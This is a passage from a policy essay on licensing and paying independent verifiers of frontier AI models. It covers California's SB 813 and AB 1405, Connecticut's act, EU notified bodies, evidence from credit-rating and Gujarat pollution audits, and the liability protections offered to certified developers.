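According to CalMatters, people who worked on California's November report argue that licensing auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate other harms later. The application procedure and conflict-of-interest rules would carry over. But expertise in pathogens wouldn't help an auditor detect discrimination in hiring, so a license to audit for catastrophic risk should not automatically cover hiring discrimination, or the reverse.

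Connecticut's limit of five independent verification organizations (IVOs) makes sense for a pilot because it gives a new agency fewer of them to oversee. If the limit were permanent, it would protect whoever applied first from better applicants that came later. High entry requirements would also keep the number of IVOs down, but would still let those better applicants in.

### Who supervises, and with what expertise

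California's Government Operations Agency includes the state's technology department, but running state computer systems takes different expertise from judging tests of frontier models. Working groups under the law are meant to supply the missing expertise, though some of their advice will come from engineers at the companies that the verifiers will assess.

Virginia planned an advisory council of up to 12 people qualified to judge applicants' plans. Under the February draft, the council could help evaluate applications. Its members could not work for AI developers or own shares in companies that did much AI business, and they had to wait a year after leaving before joining an AI company or a verifier. They would have been reimbursed for expenses but not paid. These are good rules against conflicts of interest, but few people with recent experience at the frontier would accept them without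 pay.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. This could make evaluators less reliant on developers' money, but it would also give them a strong reason to please the clearinghouse.

The supervising agency needs at least a few permanent staff who have run frontier evaluations. A state agency could also ask federal testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for help. Agencies can hire contractors to examine applications, provided the contractors don't want licenses themselves.

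### Types of applicant and credentials from elsewhere

SB 813's definition of an AI auditor covers individuals, partnerships, academic institutions, nonprofits and corporations. This seems right because legal form is a poor guide to independence. A nonprofit can depend on one developer for most of its income, and a company can have investors who also own shares in a developer.

AB 1405 gives accounting firms a small advantage by treating those in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq. These firms have long experience checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but that doesn't show that they can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. An accounting license should therefore count toward independence and record-keeping but not technical competence.

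SB 813 also requires the agency, where practicable, to accept earlier audits done under substantially similar requirements if they satisfy California's own. Mondaq gives ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, a common type of audit of a company's controls, as examples, and notes that someone would still have to check for gaps. The law has no specific rule for licenses from other states or countries. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, covers bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation under it is decent evidence that a verifier manages its audits properly, but weak evidence that it can find dangerous capabilities. The agency should find out what another authority checked and check only what is missing.

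### The European Union's notified bodies

For decades, the European Union has relied on licensed private verifiers to assess products. They are called notified bodies because when a national government approves one, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. A public database called NANDO lists each body and what it may assess.

The EU's AI Act uses this system for some high-risk AI:

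1. The applicant tells its country's notifying authority which types of AI system it wants to assess. It can attach a certificate from the national accreditation body or submit other proof of competence. Accreditation bodies assess applicants against international standards such as ISO/IEC 17065, which covers organizations that certify products.
2. The authority checks the applicant's staff, procedures, cybersecurity, insurance and independence. A notified body must be independent of the developer it assesses and of that developer's competitors. It can't offer consulting that conflicts with its independence.
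3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if it doesn't.

The AI Act is more demanding than SB 813, which requires neither a security check nor independence from competitors. However, it still relies mainly on one country's authority to examine the applicant. EU law on medical devices goes further by requiring the national authority to examine the applicant jointly with a team of experts, normally one from the Commission and two from other member states.

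The EU introduced joint assessments in 2013, after a scandal over a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system. The number of notified bodies for medical devices then fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. A stricter regulation required the remaining bodies to reapply. Only about 20 had qualified when it took effect in May 2021, and about 50 had by 2025. The shortage contributed to a backlog of devices awaiting certification, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. Tougher licensing removed verifiers but caused years of delay, and California would risk the same problem if it made verification compulsory before licensing enough verifiers.

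Notified bodies have a smaller role in AI. The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and only biometrics can require a notified body. Even there, a developer may assess its own system if it fully applies the EU's harmonized standards. Developers assess their own systems in the other seven areas, which include hiring and education. When AI is part of a product such as a medical device, the product's notified body assesses the AI, if the product needs one.

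The EU's rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2, 2025. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Frontier models are mostly outside this system because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. Other regulators could therefore copy the EU's licensing procedure, but the EU's experience doesn't yet show how well private verifiers would assess frontier developers.

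### A nonprofit with one main client

Suppose a nonprofit called Saltmarsh applies for a California license in 2027. It has 40 employees and an annual income of $10 million. It earns $6 million of that by testing models for one frontier developer, Developer X, and foundations give the rest. (Saltmarsh and its figures are invented.)

Saltmarsh already assesses risks and chooses metrics for Developer X, so it can show experience on the first criterion. The agency has to decide whether Saltmarsh's methods are good. Saltmarsh employs 30 engineers and three biologists, and it may also count outside experts it engages. The statute doesn't specify whether three biologists are enough.

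Saltmarsh's income is a harder problem. Developer X pays the same market rate whatever Saltmarsh finds, which satisfies the law's only firm rule on payment. The law doesn't limit how much of a verifier's income may come from one client. The agency must consider whether Saltmarsh manages its conflicts of interest so that money doesn't affect its judgment, but the agency has to decide for itself what would prove this.

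The regulator could start by asking what would happen to Saltmarsh if Developer X left. Saltmarsh would have $4 million a year in income and $10 million in costs. Its $3 million reserve would last six months, and balancing the budget might mean dismissing about 24 people. Saltmarsh's managers would understand this without any threat from Developer X, and a written conflict policy wouldn't make Saltmarsh less dependent on the developer.

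The last criterion is independence from the party being assessed. Saltmarsh must have no "operational or management dependence" on Developer X and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. Developer X has no seat on the board, so management dependence is unlikely. It is unclear whether getting 60% of its income from Developer X makes Saltmarsh operationally dependent. If Saltmarsh also ran its tests on $1 million of free credits from Developer X, the developer would supply $7 million of its $11 million in resources, or 64%. Losing the credits could stop the tests, which looks more like operational dependence, but the agency would again have to decide.

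Saltmarsh could also be biased when it assesses Developer Y, even though Y pays it nothing. Developer Y competes with Saltmarsh's main client, Developer X, so a harsh report on Y could please X. The EU's rule on competitors addresses this problem, but California's criteria don't mention it.

As a benchmark, the agency could use the international ethics code for accountants, which treats independence as threatened when a listed company or similar audit client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. The code generally requires the firm to resign if this continues for five years. Saltmarsh gets four times that share from Developer X. The agency might sensibly grant a provisional license that gives Saltmarsh two years to bring the share below 25%, with a second verifier reviewing its reports on Developer X and its competitors in the meantime. SB 813 doesn't mention such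 conditions, so the agency would need to write them into its criteria.

From 2029, Saltmarsh would face a stricter rule under AB 1405, which prohibits a covered audit if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. Saltmarsh could therefore hold a state license but be barred from doing such an audit of its largest client.

### Signs that a license screens nobody out

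A 100% approval rate is a warning sign of lax review, but it isn't proof, because weak applicants may have stayed away. A better test is whether the process changes anything. Some applicants should withdraw, receive narrower licenses than they wanted, or have to replace a board member or find other funders. If none of this happens in the first few years, the agency is probably approving applications without examining them closely.

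The criteria due in May 2027 will give an earlier indication. If they repeat the phrase "sufficient technical expertise" without naming any skills, the agency will struggle to justify refusing anyone. It will also struggle if applicants have to disclose conflicts of interest but no conflict can disqualify them.

The agency could also give the same hidden-problem trial to licensed verifiers and unlicensed evaluators. If both groups did equally well, the agency would not be selecting the more competent evaluators. Even without a trial, outsiders could compare each license with the verifier's staff list. For example, a verifier licensed to assess biological risks should have access to more than one biologist.

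## Choosing and paying the verifier

Under most proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose a verifier licensed by an agency and pay its fees. According to the AI Frontiers essay on developers hiring their own referees, this is a key design flaw because verifiers would depend for income on the companies they judge. Evidence from other industries supports that worry. Having someone else pay the verifiers won't help much if developers still choose them.

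### What a verifier gains from leniency

Suppose a verifier finds a serious problem in a developer's model. If it fails the model, there is a 0.5 probability that the developer will hire someone else next time. The developer's future contracts are worth $20 million to the verifier, or $4 million a year for five years. Overlooking the problem is therefore worth $10 million to the verifier on average. (These figures are invented.)

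A penalty deters this only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure exceeds $10 million. The penalty must therefore be above $200 million if the chance of exposure is 5%, or above $20 million if it is 50%. A small nonprofit could pay neither amount. Saltmarsh, the imaginary nonprofit that applied for a California license, had $3 million in reserve, so a larger fine would bankrupt it.

The threat of losing its license is more credible, because the verifier would lose its future income. If the verifier has one other client of the same value, it would lose $40 million, and the threat works once the chance of exposure is above 25%. With five such clients, a 10% chance would be enough. Frontier verifiers would probably have only two or three clients.

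Competition makes the problem worse by raising the chance that a strict verifier loses its client. If the law requires verification, a developer can't leave the only verifier, but each additional verifier gives it another option. Hadfield and Clark want verifiers to be at risk of losing clients because that keeps them efficient, but a developer can leave over a harsh finding as easily as over a high price. Standards can fall even without corruption. If three verifiers honestly disagree about how much evidence of safety is enough, developers will tend to hire the least demanding one, and the other two will shrink or relax their standards.

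Verifiers can feel this pressure even if they charge nothing, because they can't study a model that the developer won't show them. In October 2026, METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators a soft pressure that comes from needing AI companies to "want to continue to work with us," CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in." Evaluators' admissions deserve some weight because they have a strong incentive to present themselves as independent, though neither remark shows that anyone has softened a finding.

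A developer that chooses its assessor also negotiates the contract. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, where a team of six will spend four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms give Apollo some protection. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but notes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Because no law sets minimum terms, OpenAI could offer the next assessor worse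 ones.

### The race to the bottom in credit ratings

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. They sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they began charging the issuers instead. By the 2000s, banks were turning bundles of mortgages into securities, and a bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the ones that would rate it highly. About a dozen banks arranged most of these deals, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose a lot of work. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that the rating agency Moody's graded triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

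That figure alone doesn't prove that fees distorted the ratings, since the agencies also held the common belief that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide. Comparisons between raters with different incentives are better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex securities backed by other debts. The team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of a company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

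Competition seems to have contributed to inflated credit ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

The rating agencies had valuable reputations, which should have restrained them. But regulations required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so a high rating was worth buying even from an agency that investors had begun to doubt. Developers would likewise need a compulsory safety certificate whether or not anyone trusted it. AI verifiers might also find it easier than rating agencies did to keep a good reputation despite mistakes. Defaults eventually exposed bad ratings, but a verifier could overlook a dangerous model for years without any disaster revealing the mistake.

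### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on fixing the problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which they chose and paid. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

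Still, the regulator trusted the audits so little that its reviews of them were mostly a formality. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that they found eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half, 233 plants, entered the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

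- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment:** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- **Backchecks:** Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings. Their visits were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the auditor's.
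- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, to find out how honest ordinary audits were. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because passing by a wide margin would have looked suspicious.

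The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Relative to the backchecks, they reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system did. The result held within the audit firms that worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), which reported more honestly on clients that couldn't choose them.

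About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. More honest reports therefore mattered partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. The new system didn't get more plants to submit audits, and under both systems roughly three in ten submitted none in a given year.

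Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do have some nonexperimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks. Without backchecks, auditors with assigned plants and higher pay could take bribes with little risk. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor would skip measurements.

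### What carries over to AI developers

Gujarat's auditors already had to meet technical standards, but that didn't make them honest. Careful licensing of AI verifiers could fail in the same way if developers then picked the most lenient license holder. The behavior of firms that worked under both systems is the strongest reason to think the selection method matters as well as the verifier's character.

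Random assignment suits frontier AI less well because the market is much smaller. When auditors are drawn at random from dozens of firms, a plant can't easily predict who will come or build a relationship with them. Frontier AI might have five developers and two or three qualified verifiers in each field. Each developer would soon know every verifier, and people would move between developers and verifiers. Even a draw between two verifiers would stop a developer from dismissing a strict one, which is probably the draw's most useful effect.

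Accuracy is also harder to measure in AI. In Gujarat, the college staff could sample the same chimney for the same pollutant using the same method. No equivalent measurement exists for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and two competent verifiers might reach different conclusions. An agency could still backcheck narrower results, such as whether the verifier ran the tests it reported. The agency would need a larger budget than the one in Gujarat, where the whole audit cost about $1,000. METR used $400,000 in credits for its Hugging Face inquiry.

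Developers also control verifiers' access more tightly than factories do. A developer that couldn't refuse an assigned verifier might answer its questions slowly or give it a weaker version of the model. A law requiring assigned verifiers would therefore also have to guarantee their access.

Gujarat's old system was so bad that it had a lot of room for improvement. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, so assignment might change their reports by much less. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

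### What should the fee reward?

If developers no longer decide what a verifier earns, the government has to decide what to pay it for. In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The-Anh Han found that paying a bonus for each dangerous model a verifier catches could leave a market without any good regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how a population changes as its members copy whatever has worked best for others.

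The AI companies in the model compete to bring a new capability to market first. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. Each company can do safety work always, never, or only when its regulator is good.

Being a good regulator costs 1 unit of profit and, in the main example, gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Bad regulators spend nothing and catch nobody. A company that gets caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Regulators move first, and companies can see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave.

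The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under a "bounty" incentive, it pays them only for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays them all but takes the money back from any regulator that misses an unsafe company.

| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: bad regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: bad regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
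| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a bad regulator does better in every row. A larger bounty would help only briefly. If it were above about 1.67 units, regulators would gain from improving as long as companies were always unsafe. But once regulators improved, companies would start behaving safely. With no violations left to catch, regulators would stop investing, and companies could become unsafe again.

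The last row shows why the vigilant payment works. Companies behave safely under a good regulator, so it keeps the payment. When companies cut corners under a bad regulator, it fails to catch them and has to return the payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator, which is 1 unit here.

The remedy is imperfect even in the model. When companies are always safe, a bad regulator earns 1.2 units and a good one only 0.2, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe companies can return. A detection rate of around 60% best matched companies' behavior to society's interests in the model, while higher rates made companies slow down even when the risk was too low to justify it. A market with vigilant payments balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did in the model.

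Two assumptions limit what this shows about frontier AI. The model matches companies with regulators, so companies can't shop for a lenient one, and a regulator's income doesn't depend on pleasing its clients. Regulators may therefore neglect their work even without the conflict of interest that worries critics of SB 813, but the model doesn't measure how much worse that conflict would make the neglect.

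The model also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator misses. If the government discovered fewer, it would have to pay regulators more to make good regulation worthwhile for them. The payment would have to exceed 2 units instead of 1 if the government discovered half of the missed companies, and 20 units if it discovered 5%. (The 2-unit and 20-unit figures extend the model and don't appear in the paper.)

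The simulations use 50 regulators and 50 companies that learn by imitation. Bova, Di Stefano and Han acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead more than imitation implies. Five frontier developers would certainly plan ahead more, and they might notice a complacent verifier sooner than the simulated companies do.

### Remedies that let developers keep choosing

The table applies several remedies to the earlier example, in which the verifier gained $10 million by overlooking a problem.

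| Remedy | Average gain from leniency |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | $10 million |
| Pooled fees, but the developer chooses the verifier | $10 million |
| Two-year limit, but the developer chooses the verifier | $2 million in the first year and nothing in the second, plus any work that leniency attracts from other developers |
| The state assigns the verifier | Nothing from future fees |

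**A ban on result-dependent fees.** SB 813's ban outlaws the most direct bribe, a higher fee for a pass. But in the example, the verifier receives its $4 million this year whatever it finds, and it gains from leniency through contracts in later years. A written promise to renew the contract after a pass would probably break the rule, but an unspoken expectation of renewal would not.

Rating agencies agreed to a similar reform in 2008 with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. Issuers would pay an agency for reviewing a mortgage deal even if they then chose another agency's rating. An agency therefore lost less money by being strict about a single deal, but the issuer still decided which agencies to approach with the next one.

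**Pooled fees.** Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The Federation of American Scientists proposes financing auditors through a fee that companies opt into. A fund could pay verifiers enough to do the work properly, which Gujarat's old system did not. But a compulsory levy, like the one that supports the accounting standards board FASB, would be safer than an opt-in scheme, which a developer could leave if it disliked its last report.

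Pooling fees does little by itself. If the fund pays whichever verifier the developer picks, the verifier has just as much to gain from being picked. It would probably work better for the developer to pay the verifier directly but have no say in which verifier is chosen, since paying would then give the developer little influence.

**Rotation.** If a verifier could serve the same company for only two years, it would have one more $4 million contract with that company to protect in its first year and none in its second. It would have less reason to be lenient, but a reputation for leniency could still win it work from the company's rivals. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended compulsory rotation of company auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out.

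Rotation would also have drawbacks at the frontier. Each new verifier would need time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and with only two or three verifiers in a field, the developer would soon return to one it had used before.

### Assignment by the state

California's November 2026 report suggests assigning verifiers. This fits the report's wider aim, which the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes as accurate risk assessments instead of "regulatory theater." The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would make the assignments.

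Assignment is the only remedy in the table that removes the developer's power to reward a lenient verifier with more work. It also has the most direct experimental support, although the Gujarat study tested it together with other changes. Legislators have been reluctant to require it. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted 64–35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have chosen the agencies that rated new complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board.

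Developers could fairly object that an assigned verifier might lack the right expertise, have poor security, or also be working for a competitor. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that assessments done to satisfy a legal requirement can make it harder to win a company's support for deeper changes. A developer might well answer only the questions it had to if its verifier were assigned. But it could still hire other evaluators for advice, as long as they didn't also certify it.

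Assignment also gives verifiers a reason to please the agency. An official who wanted to protect a local company could send it a lenient verifier, and one who wanted to look tough could send a strict one. Assigning verifiers at random limits this, because the official then decides only which verifiers are eligible. But every eligible verifier gets work however well it performs. An agency could restore some competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose results held up when someone repeated their work, much as Gujarat paid its most accurate auditors more.

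The best arrangement for frontier developers is probably to draw a qualified verifier at random for a two-year term and pay it from a compulsory levy. A developer could reject a verifier only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, and the agency would decide whether to accept it. The law should also set the terms of access. The researchers and evaluators who signed the September 2026 letter on standards asked developers to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff and to let evaluators control what they publish. If the law guaranteed both, an assigned verifier wouldn't have to bargain for them.

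### Would insurers be stricter?

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer, unlike a verifier, loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, because it has to pay the resulting claims. It could charge a careless developer more, insist on precautions, or refuse coverage. It could also hire a verifier, which would then work for a client that wants to know about problems.

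Insurers may have reasons to invest in safety that their customers lack. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but gets no benefit from their protection. A company that insures the whole street benefits whenever a fire doesn't spread. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would have reason to pay for a safety method that all of them could use.

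Critics of the insurance market have identified several obstacles:

- **Insurers can't see the risk.** CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from a Washington think tank, argues that insurers don't know which models their customers use or whether the safeguards they claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still didn't develop a way to verify their customers' security.
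- **They may not want the business.** AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, described the technology as too much of a "black box."
- **Developers may owe too little.** Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current law, developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. An insurer has little reason to worry about harm that its customer won't have to pay for.

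The first two obstacles may be easier to overcome for frontier developers than for ordinary businesses that use AI. A law covering five developers could require them to open their systems to their insurers. Making insurers offer coverage would be harder, and if they all refused, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on frontier development unless the state intervened.

A more basic problem is that a catastrophe can cause far more damage than the insurance policy covers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. A precaution that costs $5 million a year would halve the risk. It would save society $50 million a year on average but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't demand it. The insurer is a good judge of losses up to the policy's limit,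 but it has no financial reason to care how far a disaster exceeds it.

Some proposals are meant to raise the limit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but would lose some or all of the money they put up if a defined disaster occurred. Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers to buy disaster insurance from the government, paying a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on the risk, which independent experts would help estimate, and some of the money would fund safety research.

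Catastrophe bonds would bring in more money, but investors would need someone to assess the developers. A government insurer could cover much larger losses, but taxpayers rather than its officials would pay if it underestimated the risk. Both schemes would still need competent verifiers. Insurance therefore seems more useful alongside assigned verification than in place of it, especially for serious accidents that cost less than the policy's limit.

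### Spotting developers that shop around

In Gujarat, audits were selling for less than they cost to do, and this warning sign was visible before anyone repeated a measurement. An AI agency could look for the same sign by requiring verifiers to report their fees, staff hours and computing costs for each assessment. If the fee for a complete assessment were lower than the cost of the computing time it needed, the assessment would deserve an immediate check.

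Results clustered just above the pass mark would be another sign, though five developers might produce too few results to reveal a pattern. The agency could learn more from individual cases. If a developer replaced its verifier, the agency could ask the outgoing one for its draft findings and compare them with the new verifier's report. It could also require verifiers to disclose any preliminary advice they gave to a developer that then hired another verifier. Otherwise, a developer could privately consult three verifiers and hire the one that promised to pass it, and the public would see only that verifier's report.

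## Offering legal protection to certified developers

If hiring a verifier is voluntary, developers need a reason to pay for one. SB 813 first offered them a near-complete defense against injury claims, but its last version instead had one sentence about how courts should treat an audit. Each version's value to a developer depends on where it takes effect in a lawsuit.

### How a negligence suit would proceed

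Suppose a criminal gang uses a developer's model to break into a group of hospitals and shut down their computers. Patients die or suffer injuries because staff can't see their records, and the attack ruins expensive equipment. The families and the hospitals sue the developer for $500 million. (The case is invented.)

Their main claim would be negligence. Under California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The plaintiffs would have to prove four things:

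1. **Duty.** The developer owed them a duty of care. California courts start from a general duty and then make exceptions. The developer would argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from criminals. Courts are also reluctant to find a duty to prevent purely financial losses, so the hospitals would find it harder to recover lost income than the cost of ruined equipment.
2. **Breach.** The developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. The jury might hear about its tests, its safeguards, warnings from its staff and what its competitors did.
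3. **Causation.** The lack of care caused the harm. The developer could reply that the gang would have succeeded with another company's model. It couldn't blame the AI for acting on its own, because a California law of 2025, AB 316, rules out that defense.
4. **Damages.** The plaintiffs suffered losses of a certain size. They could also seek punitive damages if they had clear and convincing evidence that the developer consciously disregarded people's safety.

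The plaintiffs might add a product liability claim, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

A legislature can protect the developer at several points in a lawsuit. An immunity, in the strict sense, bars the claim, so a court can dismiss the suit without hearing evidence on any of the four elements of negligence. An affirmative defense lets the suit go ahead, but the developer wins if it proves some additional fact, even when the plaintiffs can prove all four elements. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care affects only breach. The weakest protection lets the judge or jury weigh a certificate along with the other evidence, mostly in deciding whether there was a breach. A cap on damages would apply at the last step, limiting how much a developer found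 liable must pay.

### From a complete defense to a piece of evidence

The March 2025 text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), made it "an affirmative defense to liability" that an MRO had certified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries." The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff used both "immunity" and "affirmative defense" for this provision, while the law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield." It was formally an affirmative defense, because the developer would have had to raise it and prove that a valid certificate covered the right model on the right date. But the developer would not have had to prove that it had been careful. Once it produced the certificate, the hospitals' evidence of careless testing would no longer have mattered, so in practice the defense came close to an immunity.

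The clause was also broader than Ball's proposal, which didn't protect reckless conduct. SB 813 excluded only "intentional misconduct," so a developer that released a model knowing its safeguards were failing could probably have used the defense, as long as it didn't mean to hurt anyone.

The clause also did not limit the defense to developers. Read literally, it covered the MRO too. A family that sued an MRO for carelessly certifying a dangerous model might have lost because of the MRO's own certificate. The committee's staff thought the only party left to sue might be the Attorney General, who had licensed the MRO. California law generally protects the state from suits over discretionary licensing decisions, so a suit against the Attorney General would probably have failed too.

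The May 2025 version protected only developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations describes it as creating "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care." Plaintiffs could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it.

This presumption was probably weaker than it sounds. Plaintiffs in a negligence suit already lose if they produce no evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence would seem to overcome the presumption. Under California law, some presumptions disappear once the other side offers contrary evidence, while stronger ones hold unless the other side disproves them. The bill's wording resembles the weaker kind. If courts had read it that way, the presumption would have mattered mainly when plaintiffs had no direct evidence and asked the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself. It would not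 have helped developers against product liability claims, which don't depend on whether the developer was careful.

The Appropriations Committee's staff warned that the presumption could make trials more complex. The committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, which stopped it for the year, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy (2025). Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, said in October that the 2026 version would change the type of legal protection. His statement suggests that Fathom expected a different protection, but the January 2026 version had none.

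In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to comments from interested groups by proposing amendments that brought back a liability clause. The enacted law keeps the clause with small changes. Under the law, if a defendant's AI allegedly caused harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

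Lawyers writing for Mondaq say the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The text is more neutral, since the developer doesn't have to pass the audit and nothing stops the plaintiffs from using the report against it. AB 1405 requires reports on covered audits to include remedies for the deficiencies the auditor found. If the developer never carried out those remedies, the audit could help the plaintiffs prove breach.

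The clause also gives developers little reason to choose a licensed verifier, since it applies to any audit that follows an identified standard, whoever performs it. The link between the audit and the harm is loose too, because the final text no longer specifies, as the July wording did, that the audit be performed "on the system or model." A judge would probably still want some connection between the audit and the model that caused the injury.

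The enacted clause may not change much. California juries could already consider whether a company had followed the customs of its industry, though following them didn't prove it had been careful. Under the new clause, a developer doesn't have to persuade the judge that its audit is relevant. Another provision prevents the statute from creating liability solely because a company failed to meet a standard, but plaintiffs can still offer that failure as evidence.

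### Connecticut's conditions and the federal bills

Connecticut's legislature passed a more detailed rule in HB 5222, now *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The act replaced the similar pilot program in SB 5 and takes effect on October 1, 2027. A developer can offer evidence of verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and the suit must also concern a harm or risk that the state approved the verifier to check (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). In the hospital case, the developer could show the jury a verification that covered cyberattacks but not one that covered only data privacy.

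The developer loses the right to use this evidence if it acted recklessly or worse, made a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It can never use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

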